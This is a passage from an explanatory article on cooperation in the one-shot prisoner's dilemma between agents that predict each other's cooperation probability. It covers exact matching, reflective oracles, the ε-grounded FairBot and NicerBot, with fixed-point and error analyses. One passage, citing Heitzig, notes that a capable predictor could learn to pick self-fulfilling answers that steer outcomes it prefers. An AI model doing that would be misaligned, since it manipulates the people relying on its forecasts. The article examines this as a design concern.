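# Mutual cooperation among agents that predict each other's probability of cooperating

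## The prisoner's dilemma when players can predict each other

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles of this kind at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the name and the story of two prisoners deciding whether to confess.

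In the usual analysis, a player can neither see nor influence what the other does. In a smaller literature in game theory, computer science and philosophy, each player can predict how likely the other is to cooperate and can base its own choice on that prediction. Self-interested players can then cooperate even in a single encounter, but cooperation is not guaranteed, because two players who would return each other's cooperation would also return each other's defection. One proposed remedy is NicerBot, a rule that cooperates with a slightly higher probability than the one it predicts for the other player.

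### The payoffs

*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) uses a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. The first number in each cell below is player 1's payoff.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
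| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If player 2 cooperates, player 1 gets 3 by cooperating and 4 by defecting. If player 2 defects, player 1 gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Player 1 gets exactly 1 more by defecting in either case, so defection strictly dominates cooperation. Player 1 can reach this conclusion without assuming anything about player 2, even that player 2 is rational.

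Oesterheld describes the same game more simply in an interview, Filan's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*. Each player either raises its own payoff by 1 or raises the other's by 3. If both raise the other's payoff, each gets 3. If both raise their own, each gets 1. If only one raises its own, that player gets 1 + 3 = 4.

Players may also randomise. Let p be the probability that one agent cooperates in this encounter, its cooperation probability, and let q be the other agent's. ("Agent" here covers anything that chooses, whether a person, a program or an institution.) If the two random draws are independent, the first agent's expected payoff is the average of the four outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

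3pq + 0·p(1 − q) + 4(1 − p)q + 1·(1 − p)(1 − q)

When this is multiplied out, the pq terms cancel (3 − 4 + 1 = 0), which leaves

**expected payoff = 3q + 1 − p.**

An agent's own cooperation lowers its payoff by up to 1, and the other agent's cooperation raises it by up to 3. These effects are independent because the pq terms cancel in this payoff table. In the equally common table where a lone defector gets 5, a pq term remains, so the amount an agent loses by cooperating depends on what the other does.

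For any given q, the best choice of p is 0, by the same dominance argument. But if both agents cooperate with the same probability r, each gets 1 + 2r, which rises from 1 to 3 as r goes from 0 to 1.

### Choosing a response rule

The dominance argument compares different values of p while holding q fixed. If the other agent can predict p and react to it, q may change too. Each agent therefore has to choose a response rule, a function that takes the other agent's predicted cooperation probability and returns the agent's own. If the first agent's rule is f and the second's is g, then p = f(q) and q = g(p). Some rules ignore the prediction, such as "always defect", which sets p = 0 for every q. Exact matching is the rule p = q.

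A pair of response rules may not determine the outcome of a game, even though a pair of actions does. The agents' probabilities of cooperating have to satisfy both rules at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two ways that rules can fail to determine an outcome when agents simply cooperate or defect, rather than choosing probabilities. If one agent's rule is "do the same as the other" and the other's is "do the opposite", no pair of actions satisfies both rules. If both agents imitate, mutual cooperation and mutual defection each satisfy the rules, and the rules don't determine which one occurs.

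Allowing probabilities solves the first problem, at least in this case. "Same" means p = q, "opposite" means q = 1 − p, and both hold when p and q are one half. More generally, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees at least one consistent pair whenever both rules are continuous, meaning that a small change in the prediction never makes the response jump. Rules with jumps may have no consistent pair. For example, one agent might cooperate for certain if it predicts a probability below one half and otherwise defect, while the other exactly matches the probability it predicts. If the first agent cooperates, so does the matcher, and then the first agent's rule requires it to defect. If the first agent defects, so does the matcher, and then the rule requires the first agent to cooperate.

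A pair of probabilities is consistent, or a **fixed point**, when each agent's rule, given the other's probability, returns its own. Suppose each agent cooperates with probability p = 1/2 + q/4, where q is the probability it predicts that the other will cooperate. Setting p = q gives p = 1/2 + p/4, so the only fixed point is p = q = 2/3.

The fixed point at 2/3 is also **stable**, meaning that the agents return to it after a small disturbance. If one agent wrongly predicts 0.8, it responds with 0.7, the other responds to that with 0.675, and each further response leaves a quarter of the remaining distance to 2/3. These steps are successive revisions of the predictions before anyone acts, and the game itself still happens once. Under the steeper rule p = 2q − 1/2, cut off at 0 and 1, the fixed point (1/2, 1/2) is unstable, because a prediction of 0.6 leads to 0.7, then 0.9, then 1.

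Neither property concerns whether an agent could get a higher payoff by choosing differently. In an **equilibrium**, short for Nash equilibrium, no player gains by changing its own choice alone. At the fixed point of 2/3, each agent gets 3·(2/3) + 1 − 2/3, or about 2.33. An agent that defected while the other stayed at 2/3 would get 3, so the fixed point is not an equilibrium. An equilibrium need not be a fixed point either. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium of the original game, but it is not a fixed point for these two agents, because each would respond to a predicted cooperation probability of 0 by cooperating with probability 1/2.

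An agent that predicts the defection would not keep cooperating with probability 2/3. If one agent replaces its whole rule with "always defect" and the other predicts this correctly, the other cooperates with probability 1/2 and the defector gets 2.5. The defector still gains by switching, but only one sixth instead of two thirds. Whether a pair is an equilibrium therefore depends on whether each player chooses a probability or a rule and, if a rule, on how strongly the other's rule responds.

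### Programs that read each other

In a program game, each player chooses a rule by submitting a computer program. Each program receives the other's source code and chooses an action for its player, and the players collect the resulting payoffs. An equilibrium of the program game is a pair of programs such that neither player could do better by submitting a different one. Tennenholtz (2004) named this idea in *Program Equilibrium*, although Oesterheld traces the basic result back to McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988. The subject was almost entirely theoretical until Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had language models write and read the programs.

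The simplest players are CooperateBot and DefectBot. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) defines each as a two-line function that takes the opponent's source code as input but ignores it. CooperateBot always returns "cooperate", and DefectBot always returns "defect". When they play each other, CooperateBot gets 0 and DefectBot gets 4. Two DefectBots form an equilibrium, as mutual defection does in the original game, but two CooperateBots do not, because either player could gain 1 by switching to DefectBot.

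The early papers describe a program that does better. It compares the opponent's source code with its own, cooperates if the two are identical, and otherwise defects. Tennenholtz points out that this works because a program is both a list of instructions and a file that other programs can read. If both players submit this program, each gets 3. If one player submits a different program, the other player's program defects, so the player who deviated gets at most 1. Neither player gains by deviating, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium in a single prisoner's dilemma.

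The weakness is that the programs compare text. In conversation with Filan, Oesterheld imagines that one of the two players leaves an extra space in the code, or writes "if the programs differ, defect, else cooperate". The players had the same idea, but their code doesn't match, so both programs defect and each player gets 1. People who can talk beforehand could agree on an exact text, but people who write their programs separately are unlikely to produce the same one. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) expect a population of such programs to split into cliques that defect against each other.

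An obvious repair is to compare what the programs do instead of their text. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, in *Program Equilibrium*, consider this and judge it unrealistic for a real programming language, because no practical test can tell whether two arbitrary programs behave the same way. The exact-copy program is also not a response rule in the sense above, because it would defect against a program that was certain to cooperate with it if that program's text differed from its own. A response rule depends only on how likely the opponent is to cooperate in this encounter, and theorists have used three idealised accounts of how a player learns this probability.

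### Simulation, proof and reflective oracles

The most direct way to predict another program is to run it with one's own source code as input. If the program randomises, one run gives a single sample of its behaviour, and many runs give an estimate of its probability of cooperating. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, favour this method for opponents that are hard to interpret, such as large neural networks, because it does not require understanding the code. It works well when only one program simulates the other, but if both do, each simulation starts another and neither program ever returns an answer. The ε-grounded FairBot avoids this loop by occasionally cooperating without running anything.

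A program can instead try to prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. The proof-based FairBot of Barasz and colleagues searches for such a proof from the standard axioms of arithmetic, cooperating if it finds one and defecting otherwise. As long as the axioms prove only true statements, it never cooperates with a program that defects against it. A stray space in the opponent's code does no harm, because the proof is about what the opponent does. Two such programs both find their proofs and cooperate, by a result in logic called Löb's theorem. They avoid the earlier loop even though each is looking for a proof about the other's search for a proof.

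In practice, a program can only search for proofs up to some limit, and that limit can determine whether it cooperates. Critch and colleagues describe a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof, within a set number of characters, that its opponent will defect. With a limit of ten characters, it cooperates even with DefectBot because no proof is that short, but with a limit of a billion it finds the proof and defects. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) has since formalized the theory of such limited searches in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. However, a useful proof about an opponent like a large neural network may be impossible to find.

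The last method is a pure idealisation. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) defines a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "is the probability that this program outputs 1 greater than p?" The oracle answers yes if the true probability is above p and no if it is below, and at exactly p it may answer at random. If 1 stands for cooperation, an agent can estimate the other's cooperation probability as closely as it likes by asking about one half, then about a quarter or three quarters, and so on. The other agent's program may consult the same oracle, and no loop arises because neither agent simulates the other.

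The oracle stays consistent because it is allowed to answer at random. Consider a program that queries the oracle on whether its own probability of outputting 1 exceeds one half, then does the opposite of what the answer implies. Any definite answer would be wrong. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, and either answer is allowed. Random answers also give a consistent result when the earlier agent that cooperated only below one half meets an exact matcher, since both can now cooperate with probability one half. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that a single oracle can meet these conditions for all such programs. No program can compute such an oracle exactly, but *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows that a computation can approach one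 in the limit, getting as close as desired, though there is no way to tell at any stage how close it is. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) uses the idea in a theory of learning agents that model one another.

Perfect prediction is not enough to produce cooperation. Fallenstein and colleagues also prove that if agents use the oracle to pick whichever action pays best given what the others do, they play a Nash equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means both defect and get 1 each. Any cooperation has to come from the response rules. When two rules have several fixed points, each fixed point has a corresponding reflective oracle that reports it as the truth. For two exact matchers, one oracle gives a payoff of 3 each and another gives 1 each, and the definition of a reflective oracle does not determine which one the agents have.

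## Why exact matching does not settle on cooperation

An exact matcher sets its probability of cooperating equal to the probability it predicts for the other agent. Suppose two exact matchers predict each other correctly, and the first cooperates with probability p and the second with probability q. The first agent's rule is p = q and the second's is q = p. These are the same equation, so every shared probability from 0 to 1 is a fixed point. The agents might both cooperate for certain and get 3 each, both defect and get 1 each, or both cooperate with probability 0.3 and get 1.6 each on average. Their moves can still differ because each agent draws independently, and at a shared probability of 0.5 they differ half the time.

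If we plot p on the horizontal axis and q on the vertical axis, each agent's rule is a line, and the fixed points are where the two lines meet. For two agents with the earlier rule p = 1/2 + q/4, the lines cross once, at p = q = 2/3. Two exact matchers are unusual because their lines coincide from corner to corner, so every point on them is a fixed point. This is consistent with Brouwer's theorem, which guarantees at least one fixed point but sets no upper limit on the number.

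An exact matcher sets its probability of cooperating, p, equal to the other agent's probability, q. If the other agent follows the rule q = g(p), the fixed points are the probabilities that g returns unchanged. The only fixed point is 0 against DefectBot, 1 against CooperateBot, and 2/3 against an agent with g(p) = 1/2 + p/4. Against another exact matcher, every probability from 0 to 1 is a fixed point.

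Two matchers can fail to cooperate for three reasons, which need different remedies. Their rules do not favor full cooperation over any other level. After an error, nothing brings them back to their previous level. And if they are programs that predict by running each other, they may never act.

### The case for matching

Matching protects an agent from exploitation. With accurate predictions, a matcher cooperates with the same probability as the other agent, so p = q. Its expected payoff, 3q + 1 − p, becomes 1 + 2q, which is never below the 1 it would get from mutual defection. The other agent has the same expected payoff.

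Matching also rewards cooperation. An opponent that raises its cooperation probability by 0.1 loses 0.1 in payoff but gains 0.3 from the matcher's response. If the opponent can pick any probability and knows that the matcher will predict it correctly, its best choice is to cooperate with certainty.

That incentive has no effect on a second exact matcher, because its rule computes its probability from its prediction, without regard to payoff. Each agent would reward the other for cooperating more, but neither agent's rule makes it raise its probability first. The protection against exploitation doesn't help either. The first agent's rule keeps p from exceeding q and the second's keeps q from exceeding p, so together they require only that p and q be equal. The rules therefore don't determine the agents' combined payoff, 2 + 2(p + q), which depends on the sum of the probabilities.

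In *Pavlov Generalizes*, Demski (2019) derives matching from tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. A single encounter has no previous move, so the natural substitute is to copy what the other player is predicted to do now. Demski remarks that such agents "could end up converging to any probability of cooperation" unless each adds a small amount to its prediction. Tit for tat avoids this problem because it always cooperates on its first move, but exact matching has no first move. The algebra above supports Demski's remark, except that matchers may not converge at all, depending on how they revise their predictions.

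### What errors do to two matchers

Suppose two matchers each cooperate with probability 0.6, and the first wrongly predicts 0.7 for the second. The first moves to 0.7, the second correctly predicts this and moves to 0.7 too, and they stay there because 0.7 is also a fixed point. The earlier rules shrank or magnified such an error, but exact matching preserves it. Its fixed points are therefore neutrally stable, meaning that a small disturbance neither dies away nor grows.

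When the agents start further apart, the result depends on the order in which they revise. Suppose the first starts at 0.9 and the second at 0.2. If both revise at once, each adopts the other's old value, so they swap values forever. If they take turns and the first agent revises first, both end at 0.2 and get 1.4 each. If the second revises first, both end at 0.9 and get 2.8 each. They can also avoid swapping by each moving only a tenth of the way toward the other at every step. The gap then shrinks by a fifth each time, and they converge to 0.55, the average of their starting values.

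Random prediction errors make the level of cooperation wander. Suppose the agents take turns revising, and each prediction is equally likely to be 0.01 too high or 0.01 too low. The typical distance from the starting level grows with the square root of the number of revisions. It is about 0.1 after 100 revisions and would be about 0.5 after 2,500 if there were no limits at 0 and 1. The agents don't stay at full cooperation when they reach it, because the next underestimate lowers the level again. In the long run, they spend equal time at every level between 0 and 1 and average a payoff of about 2.

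A systematic error is worse if it leans toward defection. Suppose each agent always underestimates the other's probability of cooperating by 0.01. A fixed point above 0 would then need p = q − 0.01 and q = p − 0.01, which together give p = p − 0.02. This is impossible, so the only fixed point is full defection, where the probabilities can't go any lower. Two agents that start at full cooperation lower their probabilities by 0.01 with each revision and reach full defection after 100 revisions. If the underestimate is 0.001, they take 1,000 revisions.

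If each agent predicts 99 per cent of the true probability, the level of cooperation also falls, to about 0.37 after 100 revisions and below 0.01 after 500. It falls even if only one agent is biased. If the first underestimates by 0.01 and the second predicts perfectly, the equations p = q − 0.01 and q = p have no solution above 0. The second agent can offset this only by overestimating at least as much. NicerBot's bias toward cooperation works like a deliberate overestimate.

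### Programs that run each other for ever

These examples assume that each agent has a prediction, even if it is wrong. Two programs that predict by running each other never get a prediction, because each run must start another and wait for it to finish. Cooper and colleagues leave the payoffs undefined in such cases.

Wyeth and colleagues compare this regress to a scene in *The Princess Bride*, in which Vizzini tries to work out which of two cups Westley has poisoned, and so considers what Westley expects him to think. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* treats the same regress as a central problem for learning agents. An agent that models how others learn often wrongly assumes that they are not modelling it.

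More computing power doesn't solve the problem. Fallenstein and colleagues consider giving each program a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any ordinary program will ever finish. A program with this device could predict ordinary programs but not, in general, other programs that have the device. Ordinary randomisation is also not enough to predict every opponent's next move exactly, according to *Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading* (2026). Randomness can end the regress if a program sometimes acts without running its opponent, as the ε-grounded FairBot does.

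Limiting the depth of the simulations also ends the regress, but the programs then need a default answer for a run that reaches the limit. If the default is defection, the innermost run defects, each run outside it copies that defection, and both programs defect for certain. If the default is cooperation, both cooperate. More generally, a predictor that stops its opponent early and counts an unfinished run as defection will tend to underestimate cooperation, and even a small systematic underestimate is enough to drive two exact matchers to full defection.

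### How a reflective oracle selects a level

Programs with a reflective oracle don't need to run each other. Wyeth and colleagues give a procedure that copies another program's probability of cooperating exactly. The program draws a random number between 0 and 1, one binary digit at a time, while querying the oracle about the opponent's probability with increasing precision. It cooperates once the number is clearly below that probability and defects once it is clearly above. If the opponent cooperates with probability 0.3, the random number falls below 0.3 three times in ten, so the program cooperates at the same rate. The procedure finishes with probability 1, so two matchers that use it both reach a decision.

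How much two exact matchers cooperate depends on which reflective oracle they have. The oracle must also answer correctly about every other program, but this does not rule out any level of cooperation. Wyeth and colleagues show that if an oracle's answers are consistent for a group of programs that ask only about one another, some reflective oracle gives the same answers about that group and is also consistent about everything else. Two exact matchers form such a group, so for every level from 0 to 1, some reflective oracle reports that level.

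The proof that reflective oracles exist explains why there is so much freedom. Fallenstein and colleagues begin with a candidate, which assigns each program a probability of outputting 1 and each question a probability of the answer "yes". They then define which assignments are consistent with the candidate:

- The answers must fit the definition of a reflective oracle, given the candidate's probabilities for the programs.
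- A program's probability must follow from the probabilities of the states it can reach in its next step of computation. If the step is a fair coin flip, for example, it must be the average over the two results.

A reflective oracle corresponds to a self-consistent candidate. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which extends Brouwer's theorem to maps that return a set of points rather than a single point, guarantees that at least one exists but, like Brouwer's theorem, allows many. The choice of oracle also affects agents that maximise their own payoffs. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that for every Nash equilibrium of a game, some reflective oracle leads such agents to play it.

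Wyeth and colleagues write that a reflective oracle "selects a commonly-known fixed point". Two matchers that consult the same oracle therefore get the same level and cannot diverge. But Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify the assumption that all players use the same oracle. They speculate that it may be reasonable for members of a common culture or for parts of a single mind. If one matcher consulted an oracle that implied 0.9 and the other consulted one that implied 0.2, they would start out at different levels, and their rules would not determine which level should prevail.

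Better forecasting can't narrow the choice between levels of cooperation, because matchers cooperate at whatever rate they forecast. In *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, Kusum (2026) proves that a certain ideal predictor with access to a reflective oracle is calibrated on every sequence of outcomes. Roughly, if it keeps assigning probabilities near 30 per cent, about 30 per cent of those events occur. But calibration doesn't distinguish between levels of cooperation here. Over many separate encounters, matchers whose oracle implies 0.3 would cooperate about 30 per cent of the time, and matchers whose oracle implies 0.8 about 80 per cent of the time, so both forecasts would be perfectly calibrated.

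### Approximations and alternative oracles

Wyeth and colleagues approximate a reflective oracle by searching through a list of all possible questions. At stage k, the search has provisional answers to the first k questions, with each probability rounded to a multiple of 1/2^k, and checks them for consistency by running the programs involved for k steps. It then extends the answers to the next question in any consistent way, or backtracks if there is none.

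The order in which the search tries the possible answers determines how much two exact matchers cooperate. If the search always tries "no" first, they should settle on full defection, because "no" is a consistent answer to every question about whether a matcher's cooperation probability exceeds some threshold. If it tries "yes" first, they should settle on full cooperation. Both orders are valid ways to implement the search.

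*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* points to another arbitrary choice. A reflective oracle has to assign output probabilities even to a program that never finishes, and it may divide the probability of not finishing between the possible outputs in any way. If two programs run each other forever, the oracle can assign them any cooperation probabilities, even 0.9 for one and 0.2 for the other. The paper proposes an alternative, the reflective universal inductor, which answers questions about the forecasts of a single ideal predictor and leaves unfinished runs out of those forecasts. However, all agents that use it must share the same prior beliefs, and each can consult it only a limited number of times per action.

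One could also require an oracle to report the fixed point that is best for the players, which for two exact matchers is full cooperation. But the rule would have to specify whose payoffs count. If a third party gains when the two agents defect, no fixed point is best for everyone. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) raises a more basic objection to letting a predictor choose. In its example, a founder asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed, and investors will also read the answer. Answers of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would each come true. In Heitzig's words, "choosing among them is an act", and a capable system could learn to choose answers that lead to outcomes it prefers.

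In Heitzig's solution, the oracle reports a set of probabilities calculated by a fixed rule. A reader may act on any part of the set, or on no answer at all, and each response leads to some probability of the event. The oracle must report the smallest set that contains exactly the probabilities that can result. Heitzig also shows how to approximate this set with a computation that finishes.

For two exact matchers who both read the announcement and cooperate at the announced level, the calculation starts with what they would do if the oracle gave no answer. If they would cooperate with probability 0.4, then announcing 0.4 makes 0.4 true, and the smallest set contains only 0.4. The oracle therefore reports what the agents would have done without it. Heitzig also defines a more even-handed version, which must include every value that would come true if announced on its own. For two exact matchers,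 that version gives the whole range from 0 to 1.

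## A small bias toward cooperation

One can change the rule that the agents follow instead of what the oracle reports. Two NicerBots can't each be slightly more cooperative than the other, which rules out every shared level that satisfies two exact matchers except full cooperation, where neither agent can go any higher.

### Where the rule came from

Stuart Armstrong asked in an online post how agents with a reflective oracle could reach outcomes that are not Nash equilibria, and proposed algorithms that shift their behaviour slightly whenever some joint shift would benefit both agents. In a comment on the post, Jessica Taylor, who had helped define reflective oracles in the paper by Fallenstein and colleagues, described a simpler agent for the prisoner's dilemma called NicerBot. With a small probability ε, NicerBot cooperates outright. Otherwise it consults the oracle and cooperates with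 the same probability as its opponent. Taylor saw it as the counterpart of the proof-based FairBot for agents that predict probabilities.

A participant in an online programming tournament had suggested almost the same thing in 2013. Entrants wrote programs that would receive each other's source code. The participant's "MimicBot" usually ran its opponent and copied the result, but with a small probability it cooperated without running anything, which stopped two such programs from running each other forever. Occasionally defecting would also have prevented the endless loop, but two programs that did this would always end up defecting. Taylor's agents avoid the loop by consulting an oracle, so their ε serves only to select a level of cooperation.

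*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) presents the version that runs its opponent, called the ε-grounded FairBot. The paper compares it to tit for tat because both, in a sense, start by cooperating and then copy the opponent.

Two later descriptions of NicerBot differ from Taylor's. In Scott Garrabrant's *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation* and Demski's *Pavlov Generalizes*, the agent adds ε to its prediction. A probability can't exceed 1, so the sum needs a cap. If q is the predicted probability and p is the agent's own, the two versions are:

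- **Additive form** (Garrabrant and Demski): p = min(1, q + ε)
- **Proportional form** (Taylor): p = ε + (1 − ε)q

With ε = 0.05, an agent that predicts 0.2 cooperates with probability 0.25 under the additive form and 0.24 under the proportional form. For a prediction of 0.9, the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.905. The additive form always adds 0.05 until it reaches the cap, whereas the proportional form adds 5 per cent of the remaining distance to 1. The choice of form makes little difference when both agents predict accurately, but a large difference when they don't.

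The forms also require different information. Suppose an agent runs its opponent once, then cooperates with probability a if the opponent cooperated and b if it defected. Its overall probability of cooperating is b + (a − b)q. The proportional form is the case a = 1 and b = ε, so one run is enough. The additive form, q + ε, would need b = ε and a = 1 + ε, but a probability cannot exceed 1. An agent that follows the additive form therefore needs more information than one run provides, such as a numerical estimate of q.

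### Why only full cooperation is consistent

In the additive form, two such agents can't have a fixed point at which p is below 1. If they did, the cap wouldn't affect the first agent, so p = q + ε. Then q would be smaller than p and so also below 1, which means the cap wouldn't affect the second agent either, and q = p + ε. Substituting one equation into the other gives p = p + 2ε, which is impossible for any positive ε. So p must be 1 at any fixed point, and q = min(1, 1 + ε) = 1.

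For the proportional form, it is easier to work with the shortfall from full cooperation, 1 − p. Subtracting both sides of the rule from 1 gives

**1 − p = (1 − ε)(1 − q).**

Each agent's probability of defecting is 1 − ε times the other's, so 1 − p = (1 − ε)²(1 − p). Because (1 − ε)² is less than 1, this equation holds only if p = 1. Likewise, q = 1.

In the earlier plot of q against p, the lines of two exact matchers both lie on the diagonal. The proportional form tilts these lines slightly about the top right corner, one to each side of the diagonal, so they meet only at that corner. The additive form shifts the lines apart and keeps them parallel, so they meet at the corner only because the cap bends both toward it.

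Any positive ε is enough. Even for two NicerBots with ε = 0.000001, every reflective oracle has to report full cooperation, because any other report would be false.

Only one of the agents needs a bias, and if both have one, they can use different values of ε and different forms of the rule. If the second agent is an exact matcher, then q = p. When the first agent uses the additive form, its rule becomes p = min(1, p + ε), which holds only at p = 1. When it uses the proportional form, its shortfall is 1 − ε times the matcher's, but the two shortfalls are also equal, so both are 0. Oesterheld states the corresponding result for two ε-grounded FairBots, which both cooperate if at least one of them has an ε above 0. The result covers values of ε up to two thirds, a limit that matters for the further claim that the two programs form an equilibrium.

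More generally, full cooperation is the only fixed point if one agent always cooperates with a higher probability than it predicts for the other (or with probability 1 if it predicts 1), and the other agent never cooperates with a lower probability than it predicts. If the first agent's probability p were below 1 at a fixed point, the second agent's probability q would be at least p. If q were also below 1, the first agent would cooperate with a probability above q, so p would be greater than q, which is impossible because q is at least p. If q were 1, p would also have to be 1, which contradicts p being below 1.

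These proofs don't depend on cooperation being the better outcome. Two agents that follow p = (1 − ε)q, a small bias toward defection, have full defection as their only fixed point. The designer therefore has to know which way to bias the rule. That is easy with the payoffs used here, but *Pavlov Generalizes* points out that it can be much harder in other games, where an agent that copies cooperation has to work out what counts as cooperation, which parts of its surroundings are other agents, and what those agents value. *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation* makes the related complaint that NicerBot doesn't look like something a general theory of decision would produce. The complaint seems fair, because although the bias works, the designer puts it in by hand.

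### How quickly the agents get there

Full cooperation is also stable, and the agents move toward it from any starting level. Suppose two NicerBots with ε = 0.05 take turns revising their probabilities of cooperating, and the first to revise predicts that the other will cooperate with probability 0.2. After n revisions, the probability is 0.2 + 0.05n under the additive form, up to a maximum of 1, and 1 − 0.8 × 0.95ⁿ under the proportional form.

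| Responses | Additive form | Proportional form |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.995 |

The additive form rises at a constant rate and reaches 1 after 16 responses. Starting from 0, it would take 20, or 1/ε. The proportional form slows as it rises, because each response removes only a twentieth of the remaining shortfall. It halves the shortfall about every 14 responses and passes 0.99 at the 86th, but never reaches exactly 1.

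If only one agent is biased, the climb takes twice as long, because the exact matcher just repeats the level the NicerBot last reached. The additive form needs 32 responses instead of 16.

The order of revision no longer affects where the agents end up. Two additive NicerBots that start at 0.9 and 0.2 and revise at the same moment swap values, as exact matchers do, but both values also rise. The pair moves to (0.25, 0.95), then to (1, 0.3), and reaches (1, 1) after 16 rounds. In the proportional form, the shortfalls from 1, initially 0.1 and 0.8, change places and shrink by 5 per cent each round.

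A smaller ε slows convergence. With ε = 0.005 and a start of 0.2, the additive form needs 160 responses to reach 1, and the proportional form needs about 870 to pass 0.99. An agent that reasons through successive revisions may run out of time before it finishes. A reflective oracle reports a fixed point directly, so agents with access to an oracle can use as small an ε as they like.

### What the bias costs

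Against DefectBot, q is 0 and both forms cooperate with probability ε. NicerBot's expected payoff is 1 − ε, compared with 1 for an exact matcher. With ε = 0.05, NicerBot gets 0.95 and DefectBot gets 1.15. Oesterheld finds the same leftover cooperation in an ε-grounded FairBot, which still cooperates with probability ε when an unusually cautious proof-based program defects against it.

If the opponent's q does not depend on what NicerBot does, the bias lowers NicerBot's expected payoff by at most ε. An exact matcher would get 1 + 2q. The additive form gets ε less than that until it reaches the cap, and the proportional form gets ε(1 − q) less. With ε = 0.05 and an opponent that cooperates half the time, the loss is 0.05 for the additive form and 0.025 for the proportional form. Whatever the opponent does, NicerBot's expected payoff never falls below 1 − ε. Against an exact matcher, NicerBot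 gets 3, whereas a second exact matcher could get anything from 1 to 3.

In conversation with Filan, Oesterheld considers a player who cooperates 95 per cent of the time instead of always, and says it is unclear how much the other player should punish the missing 5 per cent. With ε = 0.05, the proportional form of NicerBot responds to 0.95 with 0.9525, almost the same as an exact matcher. The additive form responds with 1, so it does not punish the shortfall at all. This leniency affects whether two such agents are in equilibrium, and one problem Garrabrant lists is that NicerBot is not a best response to itself.

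### When both agents underestimate

A systematic underestimate drives exact matchers to full defection. NicerBot's bias favors cooperation, and how well it counteracts the underestimate depends on which form of the bias the agents use.

Suppose each agent underestimates the other's probability of cooperating by δ, with predictions never going below 0. An additive NicerBot predicts q − δ and adds ε, so its net bias is ε − δ. If δ is smaller than ε, the net bias still favours cooperation, so the earlier proof applies unchanged and the agents cooperate fully. If δ is larger than ε, each response lowers the level until the prediction reaches 0, and the agents end up cooperating with probability ε. If δ equals ε, the errors cancel the bias and the agents become exact matchers again at every level from ε to 1.

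The proportional form gives p = ε + (1 − ε)(q − δ). Its bias shrinks as cooperation rises and disappears altogether at 1, so full cooperation can't survive even a tiny underestimate. The agents settle where the shrinking bias just offsets the constant error. Setting p = q gives

**p = 1 − (1 − ε)δ/ε.**

For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, p is 1 − 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.81, and each agent gets 2.62 instead of 3. The formula holds for δ up to ε, where it gives p = ε. For larger errors, the prediction is 0 and p stays at ε.

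| Each agent underestimates by | Exact matching | Additive form, ε = 0.05 | Proportional form, ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any level | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 1 | 0.81 |
| 0.03 | 0 | 1 | 0.43 |
| 0.05 | 0 | any level from 0.05 to 1 | 0.05 |
| 0.06 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

These figures follow from the definitions of the rules. They are calculations, not experimental results.

The additive form does at least as well in every row, but it fails abruptly. Two agents with ε = 0.05 get 3 each if they underestimate by 0.049, but 1.1 each if they underestimate by 0.051. A designer who watched them cooperate perfectly would have no warning that they were close to failing. With the proportional form, cooperation falls steadily as the error grows, so the designer could notice the problem earlier.

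The designer could also choose a larger ε. When δ is 0.01, the proportional form needs an ε of at least 1/11, or about 0.09, to keep the probability of cooperation at 0.9 or above, and at least 1/6, or about 0.17, to keep it at 0.95 or above. The expected loss against DefectBot rises by as much as ε does, from 0.05 to 0.17. The additive form needs an ε only a little above 0.01 to maintain full cooperation despite this error, so it loses much less against DefectBot if the designer knows how large the errors can be.

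Rounding can produce such errors even when the oracle is perfect. Suppose two additive NicerBots with ε = 0.05 estimate each other's probability of cooperating by asking the oracle yes-or-no questions that each halve the remaining range, then predict the bottom of the final range. After four questions, the range is 1/16 (0.0625) wide. If one agent cooperates with probability 0.05, it falls in the lowest range, so the other predicts 0, adds 0.05 and cooperates with probability 0.05 too. Both then stay at 0.05, and they could also get stuck at 0.1125, 0.175 or a similar point in any of the sixteen ranges. A fifth question narrows the range to about 0.031, which is less than ε, so adding 0.05 always lifts an agent out of its current range and full cooperation is again the only fixed point.

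The proportional form can avoid rounding altogether, because an agent with a reflective oracle can copy a probability exactly, as described earlier.

### Errors in both directions

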